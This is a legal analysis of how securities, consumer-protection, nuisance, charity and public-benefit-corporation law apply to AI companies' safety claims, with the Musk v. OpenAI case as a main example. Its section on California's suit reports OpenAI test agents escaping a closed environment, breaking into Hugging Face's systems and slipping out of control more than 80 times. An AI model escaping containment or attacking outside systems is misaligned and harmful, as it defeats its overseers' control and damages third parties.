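Investors have the most money at stake and some of the strongest remedies. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must prove that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that they relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes it easier to sue over the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, which includes the prospectus, because buyers of those shares do not have to prove that the company knew its statement was false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal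 markets regulator, can also sue for fines and court orders.

Damages under section 11 cannot exceed the public offering price of the shares, so Anthropic's liability for a serious falsehood in its prospectus could in theory approach the $81.3 billion it raised in November 2026. Section 11 protects only people who bought shares, so someone injured by an Anthropic model could not sue under it, however misleading the prospectus was.

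Most mission statements cannot support a securities claim because courts treat them as puffery, meaning praise or optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. "We are committed to safety" does not help anyone work out what a share is worth, and no particular fact would prove it false. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard stockholders that the company's statements about ethics had misled them. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had publicly championed the company's ethics code, then resigned in 2010 over violations of it. The court called such a code "inherently aspirational". Courts would probably treat OpenAI's sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity the same way.

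Risk warnings also protect a company, because an investor who was told that a disaster might happen will struggle to argue that the company hid the risk. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November 2026 warned that "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. Anyone who bought shares after that warning would find it hard to claim that Anthropic had presented its technology as safe.

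A company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already occurred. Google discovered in 2018 that a flaw in its social network had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue on this basis, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI company might face a similar claim if it warns investors that its models "could" escape its control when they already have.

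### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated, and his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that he had subpoenaed the company for information. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

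Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* combines a claim under the Unfair Competition Law with one for public nuisance. The deception allegations concern what OpenAI had told the public about its testing. In Bonta's account, OpenAI gave repeated assurances that:

- it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- it monitored its models robustly;
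- its closed test environments were strong enough to stop models from breaking out and doing real damage;
- it ran experimental sessions under strict control and with constant oversight.

A court can compare the claim of "constant oversight" with OpenAI's account that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed some protections during testing, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and broke its internal policies. Those policies may not have been binding in themselves, but if OpenAI told the public it had safeguards that it knew it was not applying, that is evidence of deception.

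Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words. A sentence such as "we monitor our models" describes a practice and does not guarantee that monitoring will catch everything. OpenAI could also point out that it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Bonta cites those warnings as proof that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. He does not have to show that any ChatGPT customer relied on the assurances or lost money, which would probably be the hardest part of a private lawsuit.

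Bonta can also argue that the testing was unfair even if every public statement about it was accurate. His public-nuisance claim does not depend on a promise either. In California, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number matters because a court is more likely to order changes to stop a continuing danger than to keep a single accident from happening again.

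California has used nuisance law against dangerous products before. In 2017, an appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was harmful. They later agreed to pay $305 million. OpenAI could answer that lead paint was present in people's homes, while many of the 80 incidents may have affected nobody outside the company. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) pointed out that the Guardian reported the number without explaining what the incidents were.

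California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the allegedly risky conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) describes the money sought as damages, but the complaint's title specifies civil penalties, which go to public funds rather than to Hugging Face.

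OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling, saying it answered his subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages.

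Pointing out that other laboratories have the same problem is a weak defence to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people. It may help more against the nuisance claim, because a court could consider how other careful developers test their models when deciding whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable.

The complaint's first page does not cite SB 53. This may be partly because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a $1 billion damage threshold, and the Hugging Face attack did far less damage than that. Bonta has separate powers over OpenAI as a charity regulator. In 2025 he obtained safety promises from the company, which his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

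### The FTC investigation and a private lawsuit

The FTC is looking into similar questions. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, first reported that the agency had sent legal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC sent them on 14 October, and each ran to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which credits that reporting. The agency requested records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew internally.

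On 26 October, while Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence, and they do not mean that it has found a violation.

In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies' warnings are true, whereas Bonta's deception claim is that OpenAI's reassurances were false. The nonprofits cite Anthropic's statement about the insurance industry as evidence that the company knows how much harm its products could do. A warning that protects Anthropic from claims by its investors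 may therefore help other plaintiffs who sue it.

The nonprofits are asking only for a court order, and they must first show standing. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 when it ruled that an organisation can qualify if it spent its own resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, though money spent preparing the lawsuit does not count.

### Three sentences put to the test

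Suppose the board that was weighing a six-month delay decides to release its model at once and save the $10 billion. The company is large enough that SB 53's full duties apply to it, and it has sold shares to the public. The table shows how the law would treat three sentences on the company's website. The last was false when the company wrote it, because no laboratory had tested the model.

| Sentence | Deceptive-practice law | SB 53 | Securities law |
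|---|---|---|---|
| "We develop AI responsibly." | Almost certainly puffery | Too vague to be materially false | Almost certainly puffery |
| "We will publish an outside safety test at least 180 days before every release." | Enforceable if the company never meant it, or kept advertising it after deciding to ignore it | Enforceable if it is part of the company's safety framework | Enforceable if it misled investors when made and they lost money |
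| "An outside laboratory tested this model and found no catastrophic risk." | Enforceable if it was likely to affect customers' decisions | Enforceable | Enforceable if it misled investors and they lost money |

The law is easiest to enforce against the false sentence. The FTC could obtain an order, and California could seek penalties under both of its laws. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 customers who saw the sentence, the maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law would be $250 million. Customers who paid for the model because of the sentence could ask for their money back, and investors could sue if the share price fell when the public learned the sentence was false.

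The 180-day promise is harder to enforce, because breaking it does not prove that the company was lying when it made the promise. OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its safety team raises the same difficulty, and probably few people bought ChatGPT because of that pledge. SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring large developers to follow their frameworks, whatever they intended when they wrote them. But if releasing the model early counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.01% of what the company saves by not waiting. The board could avoid even this penalty by removing the 180-day rule from the framework before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

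## The nonprofit corporation and its charitable assets

The law requires a nonprofit corporation to keep using its money and property for the public purpose it raised them for. This gives it much less freedom to change its purpose than a company has to change its published safety framework, which the company can weaken by posting a new version with its reasons. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against it depended on whether this legal requirement still applied to the money he had given.

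### No owners and no payouts

A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders, so nobody can take it over by buying shares. Any surplus has to go to the purpose in its certificate of incorporation. If a charity closes, any assets left after paying its debts must go to another charitable use, so its founders and staff cannot divide them among themselves.

Most US charities also have a federal tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code. A corporation can lose this exemption and still exist. To qualify, an organisation must operate "exclusively" for purposes such as charity, education or scientific research, though the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tolerates an insubstantial amount of other activity. An exempt organisation pays no income tax on money it earns by pursuing its mission, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

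Federal tax law enforces the ban on payouts to insiders by penalising excessive salaries. Suppose a charity pays its chief executive $1 million for work worth $400,000. The chief executive must return the extra $600,000 and pay a 25% tax on it ($150,000). A chief executive who doesn't return the money in time owes a further 200% tax on it ($1.2 million).

The law also allows a charity to enrich outsiders only as an incidental result of serving the public. A hospital can hire a builder who makes a profit, but a charity that exists mainly to get work for one builder can lose its tax exemption.

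The limit on private benefit is awkward for a charity whose research makes investors and employees rich. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that there was nothing improper about its arrangement. They compared it to Mozilla, a nonprofit foundation that owns the company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison is imperfect because the Mozilla Foundation owns its company outright, while OpenAI had sold outside investors a claim on its profits. In private, OpenAI took the risk seriously. The restructuring plans Sam Altman shared with Microsoft in 2022 included removing the nonprofit from formal control to "mitigate private benefit risk", according to the federal judge in Musk's case (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

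### When a charity changes its purpose

A nonprofit's board can usually amend the purpose clause, but in California, assets the charity has already raised for one purpose generally must still be used for that purpose. If the purpose becomes impossible or impracticable, a court can approve a similar one under the doctrine of cy pres.

The leading California case, *Holt* (1964), concerned a college of osteopathy that decided to become an ordinary medical school. The California Supreme Court let a minority of the college's trustees sue to stop the change, because the college had raised its money to teach osteopathy. It did so even though both kinds of school train people to treat the sick and the new one might well have done more good.

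A charity may also sell its business to investors, but it must get fair value and the proceeds must still be used for charitable purposes. When the health insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company in the 1990s, roughly $3 billion went to two new health foundations. Critics of OpenAI cited such conversions as a precedent. OpenAI replied that it was not converting its nonprofit, because the nonprofit would keep control of the business.

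Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, gives directors more discretion. Its Supreme Court held in 1991 that directors of a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance the charity's purpose, but it judged their decisions by corporate law standards, which are generally less strict than those for trustees. OpenAI therefore had a reason to prefer Delaware law. Gonzalez Rogers instead applied California law to the question of who could sue, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets and done most of its work there.

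### Why the attorney general sues for the public

A charity's beneficiaries are the public, or some broad part of it, so no particular person has a clear claim to its money. States give the attorney general the job of enforcing the charity's purpose, because directors could ignore it if no one could sue, and charities would spend much of their income on lawyers if every citizen could. Directors can usually sue as well, so a dissenting director is one of the few private people with a clear right to take a charity to court.

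An attorney general has limited staff to oversee many charities, and may be reluctant to challenge a large local employer. OpenAI reported its for-profit subsidiary to the California attorney general's office in 2020, and no lawsuit followed.

Citizens can ask the attorney general to act. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In California, a private person can also apply for relator status, which is permission to sue on the attorney general's authority. Bonta's office refused Musk's application in April 2025 and said that the questions about OpenAI's tax exemption were for the IRS.

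Donors have traditionally had little more legal power over a completed gift than other citizens, because the gift no longer belongs to them. The main exception is a donor who gave the money on specific terms.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2019

OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation stated that its purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology was to benefit the public, and OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit", releasing it for anyone to use and modify, but only "when applicable", which the board could decide. OpenAI later replaced this purpose with ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The newer purpose is more ambitious but gives the board more freedom, because the board can defend a for-profit subsidiary or a secret model as a means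 to that end.

Musk, one of OpenAI's largest early donors, gave about $38 million. This included quarterly gifts of $5 million, which he stopped in 2017, and $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020. By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. According to OpenAI, its 2020 language model GPT-3 took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

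Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". In September 2017 Musk told the other three to go off on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent.

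In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit board's control. The nonprofit moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property, and all its employees, into the subsidiary. In return it received a stake that OpenAI says matched the assets' fair market value, based on an independent valuation. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. From then on, the charity's main assets were a financial interest in a business and the power to control it.

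### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI limited what investors and employees could earn from the subsidiary, with anything above the limits going to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits would otherwise have been $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $500 million. If the share were $600 million, the investor would keep all of it.

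A cap this high would not have restrained ordinary profit-seeking, because venture investors are very happy with a return of 100 times and very few companies ever produce one. The cap was for the extreme case in which AGI created more wealth than any company had before, and it would then have sent most of that wealth to a charity. An OpenAI representative testified that the subsidiary's overall cap was "north of $250 billion" and that the nonprofit would receive the residual returns only after that cap was reached.

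Later investors got lower multiples. The figures for Microsoft come from Gonzalez Rogers's order.

| Microsoft's investment | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (2019) | $20 billion | 20 times |
| $2 billion (2021) | $12 billion | 6 times |
| $10 billion (2023) | $60 billion at first | 6 times |

The last limit was due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. If the increases compounded, it would reach about $124 billion after four increases. A cap that grows this fast still formally exists, but the later the profits arrive, the less of them the nonprofit is likely to receive.

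OpenAI abolished the cap in its October 2025 recapitalisation, when the nonprofit exchanged its capped stake and its claim on the residue for ordinary shares in the new public benefit corporation. OpenAI had explained in its letter to Bonta five months earlier that many potential investors had turned it down because they wanted conventional shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure.

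A simplified example shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Suppose the caps add up to $300 billion, and compare the nonprofit's claim on everything above that with owning a quarter of the company. (The example ignores a separate capped stake that the nonprofit also held, and any new investors.)

| Total returns over the company's life | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with a quarter of the stock |
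|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $50 billion |
| $400 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $900 billion | $300 billion |

The exchange made the nonprofit better off if OpenAI became merely a very successful company, and much worse off if it became the kind of company its founders had worried about. That may have been a fair trade for the investment OpenAI needed, but the public had no vote on it. The nonprofit's board could agree to the change with the investors, and among outsiders, only the attorneys general of California and Delaware had clear authority to challenge it on the public's behalf.

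### Did Musk's donations create a charitable trust?

Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024. To win on his main claim, he had to establish that his donations created a charitable trust, that OpenAI breached it, that he had standing to enforce it, and that he had sued in time.

A charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose and a donor who intends to bind the recipient. An unrestricted gift to a charity does not create one. In Gonzalez Rogers's example, a gift for a hospital's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift to support medical research does, even though research is already part of the hospital's work.

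Musk argued that he donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI answered that he had donated to support the organisation generally. The evidence is mixed. Musk's September 2017 ultimatum reads like a condition, but he had already given most of the money by then, and he had also proposed a for-profit route himself.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). According to Fortune (2025), she strongly indicated that if a trust existed, she would be inclined to stop the for-profit business from leaving the nonprofit's control. In January 2026 she ruled that both sides had strong enough evidence to require a trial.

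Musk also had an argument that did not depend on private terms. Under California's law on charitable fundraising, a charity that accepts a donation holds it in trust for the purposes it declared when it asked for the money. MLex reported that OpenAI saw no legal or factual basis for applying this law to Musk and did not want the jury to hear about it. If the argument had succeeded, many ordinary donors to AI charities might have been able to make it too, even if they had not negotiated any terms.

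### Did OpenAI breach it?

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and started selling the Picassos. The nonprofit had handed its staff and technology to a business that made its leaders extremely rich. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake is worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

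Molo also had Brockman's private notes from 2017. In one, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". In another, he called it "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk. The notes are strong evidence that Brockman doubted his own assurances, but weaker evidence of a breach of trust, because in 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary under the nonprofit's control rather than converting the nonprofit.

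OpenAI denied that anyone had promised Musk it would stay a nonprofit forever. It also argued that the charity had done very well, and its lawyers repeatedly pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. That figure is a good answer to a charge that the charity's assets were drained, but a larger endowment would not have been a defence for the osteopathy college, because the trustees' complaint was about how the college used the money.

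If Musk's two terms existed, OpenAI had a better defence on staying a nonprofit than on open source. OpenAI, Inc. has remained a nonprofit throughout, so OpenAI broke the first term only if it meant that the research itself had to stay in the nonprofit. But in 2019 OpenAI granted Microsoft an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise a model, and agreed that the model could not be open source during that year.

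### Could Musk enforce it?

In its motion for summary judgment, a request to decide a case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing. He had given the money indirectly, first through another charity that collected donations for OpenAI and later through donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity run by a firm such as Fidelity. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can recommend where it goes. OpenAI also argued that even a direct donor could not have brought the claim.

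Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments. The *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of US law, used to bar the person who created a charitable trust from enforcing it, but the current edition expressly allows it. California courts had already let a donor sue the foundation of the University of California, Los Angeles, over an endowed chair in heart and chest surgery. Musk had recommended the grants that the donor-advised funds made to OpenAI. The judge reasoned that if donors lost standing by giving through an intermediary, many charitable trusts would become harder to enforce.

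This is probably the most useful part of the case for future donors, although other judges do not have to follow it. It gives anyone who donates to an AI charity a reason to put their conditions in writing. It does not help people who use OpenAI's products or might be harmed by its mistakes, because they did not donate to it.

### Did he sue in time?

Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust. The clock started when he discovered the breach or should have discovered it, so he needed that date to be no earlier than August 2021. OpenAI had several earlier dates to offer:

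- In 2017, by his own testimony, Musk began to suspect that he was being "swindled".
- In August 2018, Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary.
- In March 2019, Altman sent him a draft of the announcement. Musk asked OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.
- In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

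Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him only part of the story. In a 2019 message, Altman said investors understood that they "should never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the cap was or told him that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved. Musk dated his discovery to 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. At trial he said this deal removed the profit caps, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the $60 billion limit on Microsoft's return.

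The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had accused the defendants of breach of trust and of unjust enrichment, or unfairly keeping a benefit at his expense. Because of the time limit, the jurors also cleared Microsoft, which Musk had accused of assisting the breach. When the verdict came, a witness for Musk was telling the judge that $134 billion of OpenAI's value could be traced to Musk's donations. Musk had wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman to be removed from its board.

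The verdict was advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", as DW reported.

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. The jury found only that Musk should have sued earlier, which was the first question on its form, and did not reach the questions about the trust or its breach. Musk was therefore wrong to say afterwards that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, also went too far when he said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts".

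Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and that his lawyers were preparing the appeal later that month. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and when Musk should have known is largely a question of fact. Even if he won the appeal, the most likely result would be another trial. His antitrust claims against OpenAI are separate and do not depend on whether a trust existed.

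The time limit makes it difficult for donors to challenge a charity that changes gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have said that the nonprofit was still in charge and that investors had not yet made any money. By the time the profits were obvious, the time limit had passed. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* cites the case as evidence that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules. California's attorney general has more time, generally ten years for claims over charitable assets, and is not bound by the verdict against Musk.

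### Research bodies that stayed nonprofit

The Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI and METR have each kept their main research inside a nonprofit. They could do so largely because they need far less money than OpenAI.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute in 2014 and paid for most of its work. The institute releases its OLMo language models together with the training data and code, so other researchers can study how the models were made. No investor can demand that it keep the next model private in order to sell it. But the nonprofit form does not require this openness. Unless the purpose clause or a donor's terms require it, the board could publish much less, subject to the tax rules on research in the public interest. The form also does not prevent people and ideas from moving to for-profit companies. Xnor.ai, which grew out of the institute, was an ordinary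 startup, and Apple bought it in 2020.

EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open alternative to GPT-3. It released several models and a large set of training text before it became a nonprofit in 2023. By then, some of its leading members had left to found Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety company. EleutherAI's early backers included the for-profit AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face, which could not buy it or take a share of its income. But a small organisation that depends on donated money and computing power has to choose projects that somebody will support.

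METR, which evaluates AI models, split off from another nonprofit in 2023. It has no stockholders who would profit from a favourable result, and it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. This makes its findings more credible than a company's tests of its own models. But its legal form gives it no right to inspect anyone's models, so it needs those companies to give it access to unreleased ones, and a company that dislikes its conclusions could refuse next time.

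### The six-month delay before a nonprofit board

Suppose the board weighing a six-month delay runs a nonprofit whose purpose is to ensure that AI benefits humanity. There are no investors, so the charity itself would lose the $10 billion in revenue. The directors may consider that loss only for its effect on the purpose, and they cannot release the model to raise the value of anyone's shares. They can release it if they believe the money would pay for research that prevents more harm than the delay would, but otherwise they should wait.

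A nonprofit with a narrower purpose, such as funding and distributing AI technology, could more easily argue that an early release is what its donors paid for.

If the nonprofit controls a for-profit subsidiary, as OpenAI's did from 2019, investors would lose much of the $10 billion. The directors still owe their duty to the nonprofit's purpose, as OpenAI had warned its investors in advance. But the investors can refuse to put in more money, and employees with a stake in the profits may side with them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff supported him, and he returned within days.

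A court is unlikely to settle the matter. An attorney general could intervene if the directors released the model to enrich themselves, but would probably not challenge an honest judgement about how best to serve humanity. The people exposed to the risk could write to the attorney general but could not sue the directors for neglecting the charity's purpose, even though they are among those it exists to benefit.

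## The public benefit corporation

A nonprofit has no shares to sell, which is why OpenAI first created a capped-profit subsidiary and later replaced it. A public benefit corporation (PBC) can sell ordinary shares, and the law does not cap its investors' returns. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs. Delaware's rules for the form take up eight short sections of its corporation law, and a PBC is otherwise an ordinary corporation.

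### Choosing a public benefit

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation that is intended to produce a public benefit and "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner". A PBC's certificate of incorporation must state in its heading that the company is a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit in its purpose clause.

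A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative effect, on people, organisations, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The effect may be artistic, economic, medical, scientific or technological, among other kinds. Making AI accidents less likely and making office software more efficient would both qualify. No state official checks whether the benefit is worth having or whether the company produces it.

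The wording of the purpose clause affects how easily anyone can tell whether a board has neglected the company's purpose. *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020) advises companies to choose a purpose narrower than a general promise to do good, but broad enough that they will not have to keep amending it. A company that feeds schoolchildren should name nutritious school meals as its benefit, rather than its current method of delivering them. Anthropic's purpose clause, which refers to the "long-term benefit of humanity", is much broader. A clause about preventing AI-assisted biological attacks would be easier to test, but it would leave out every other danger.

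### The balancing duty

Section 365 requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate. It does not rank or weight them, so a board may put the public benefit first in one decision and profit first in the next.

Under the same section, directors satisfy their fiduciary duties if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". To win on the last point, a plaintiff must show that no sensible person would have approved the decision, not just that most would have decided differently. Courts give directors of ordinary corporations similar deference.

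Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo describe two ways a board can breach the duty. It can stop pursuing one of the three interests, or pursue one so weakly that it is consciously disregarding that interest. It can also pursue all three but make a trade-off that no rational person would make. A board risks the first kind of breach if it never asks whether its new model could hurt anyone, but it probably does not breach the duty if it reads the safety report and debates it for an afternoon before releasing the model.

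Under section 365, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, even if the holding is large, unless it would also do so in an ordinary corporation. Suppose a director holds $1 billion of shares in a $1.5 trillion company, and the board is considering a delay that would cost the company $10 billion. If the share price fell in proportion, the director would lose about $6.7 million but would not be conflicted merely for owning the shares.

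Even a plaintiff who wins is unlikely to get money from the directors. Delaware lets any corporation waive its directors' liability in damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, a failure to balance interests is neither of these if the directors had no conflict of interest, unless the certificate provides otherwise. A stockholder would then have to ask for a court order instead of damages.

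### The report to stockholders

Under section 366, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must contain the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

The board therefore chooses the standard for judging its own work and decides whether it has met it. An AI company could use the number of safety papers it publishes as its standard, report that the number rose, and conclude that it had succeeded, even if its models had become more dangerous. The statement would comply with section 366 as long as the figures were accurate.

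Delaware does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outside party check it. *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (Goodwin, 2020) describes these terms as less onerous than other states'. A PBC's certificate or bylaws can require more frequent statements, publication, or certification by an outside body. A listed company's statement is likely to become public anyway, because anyone can buy a share.

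### Who can sue

The people a PBC is meant to benefit cannot sue its directors for neglecting them. Section 365 provides that directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects them. If a company's certificate promises to benefit humanity, a person who owns no shares has no claim under it. The PBC statute also does not give the attorney general the role that charity law does.

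Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 excludes most of them. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares when they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

| Company | Value of 2% of the shares | Stake needed to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, worth $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
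| Listed, worth $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million |
| Unlisted, worth $40 billion | $800 million | $800 million |

At Anthropic's valuation when it went public, the threshold is therefore $2 million instead of $30 billion, or roughly one share in every 750,000. Two hundred people with $10,000 of stock each could meet it together, as could a single employee with $2 million in stock, who might also know what the board had been told about a model's risks. Going public makes the balancing duty much easier to enforce, although most discussion of the listing has been about the added pressure to make money.

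A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must also normally have owned shares at the time of the decision, so a campaign group cannot buy shares after a bad decision in order to challenge it. The stockholder must first ask the board to act, or show that asking would be pointless. But Section 367 covers only the balancing duty, so someone with a single share could probably still sue to obtain an overdue report.

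### How the law changed in 2020

Delaware at first made it hard for an existing company to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). The General Assembly's 2013 law, *Chapter 122*, required approval from 90% of every class of shares, including normally nonvoting shares. A PBC needed approval from two-thirds of every class to give up that status. The legislature has since lowered both requirements.

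| Rules from | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of every class | Two-thirds of every class |
| 2015 | Two-thirds of voting stock | Two-thirds of voting stock |
| 2020 | Majority of voting stock | Majority of voting stock |

The 2020 act, the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256*, repealed the special votes, leaving only the majority required for an ordinary change to the certificate. In a company with 90 million voting shares, stockholders with just over 30 million could previously block it from giving up PBC status, but now they need 45 million. The board must still propose the change, so directors who want to keep the status can refuse to put it to a vote. A company can also write a higher threshold into its certificate.

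Before 2020, stockholders who had not supported a change to PBC status could sometimes demand that the company buy them out at a fair value set by a court. Listed companies had been exempt from this rule since 2015, according to the law firm WSGR, and the 2020 act abolished it for the rest. A private company can now become a PBC without the risk of having to pay a large sum to dissenting investors.

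The 2020 act also gave directors more protection. It made it the default rule that a director without a conflict of interest is not disloyal for failing to balance interests. Previously, that rule applied only if a company put it in its certificate. The act also added the provision on directors' shareholdings and extended the 2% threshold from suits on the company's behalf to every kind of action to enforce the balancing duty.

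A nonprofit corporation without stock still cannot merge with a PBC, so OpenAI's original charity could not have merged into its for-profit business. It had to remain a separate organisation and hold shares.

### Ordinary corporations, nonprofits and B Corps

The PBC is easy to confuse with the "B Corp" certificate, which B Lab, a private nonprofit, issues. B Lab assesses how a company treats workers, customers and the environment, and can withdraw the certificate. A company can be a PBC without the certificate, and the certificate does not by itself change directors' duties under Delaware law. But B Lab asks companies to adopt a suitable legal form where one is available. Etsy, the online marketplace, gave up its certificate in 2017 rather than become a PBC.

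| | Who receives the profits | What directors must serve | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Stockholders | The corporation and its stockholders | Stockholders |
| PBC | Stockholders | A balance of three interests | Stockholders above the threshold |
| Nonprofit corporation | No one; any surplus goes to the purpose | The stated purpose | Mainly the attorney general and directors |
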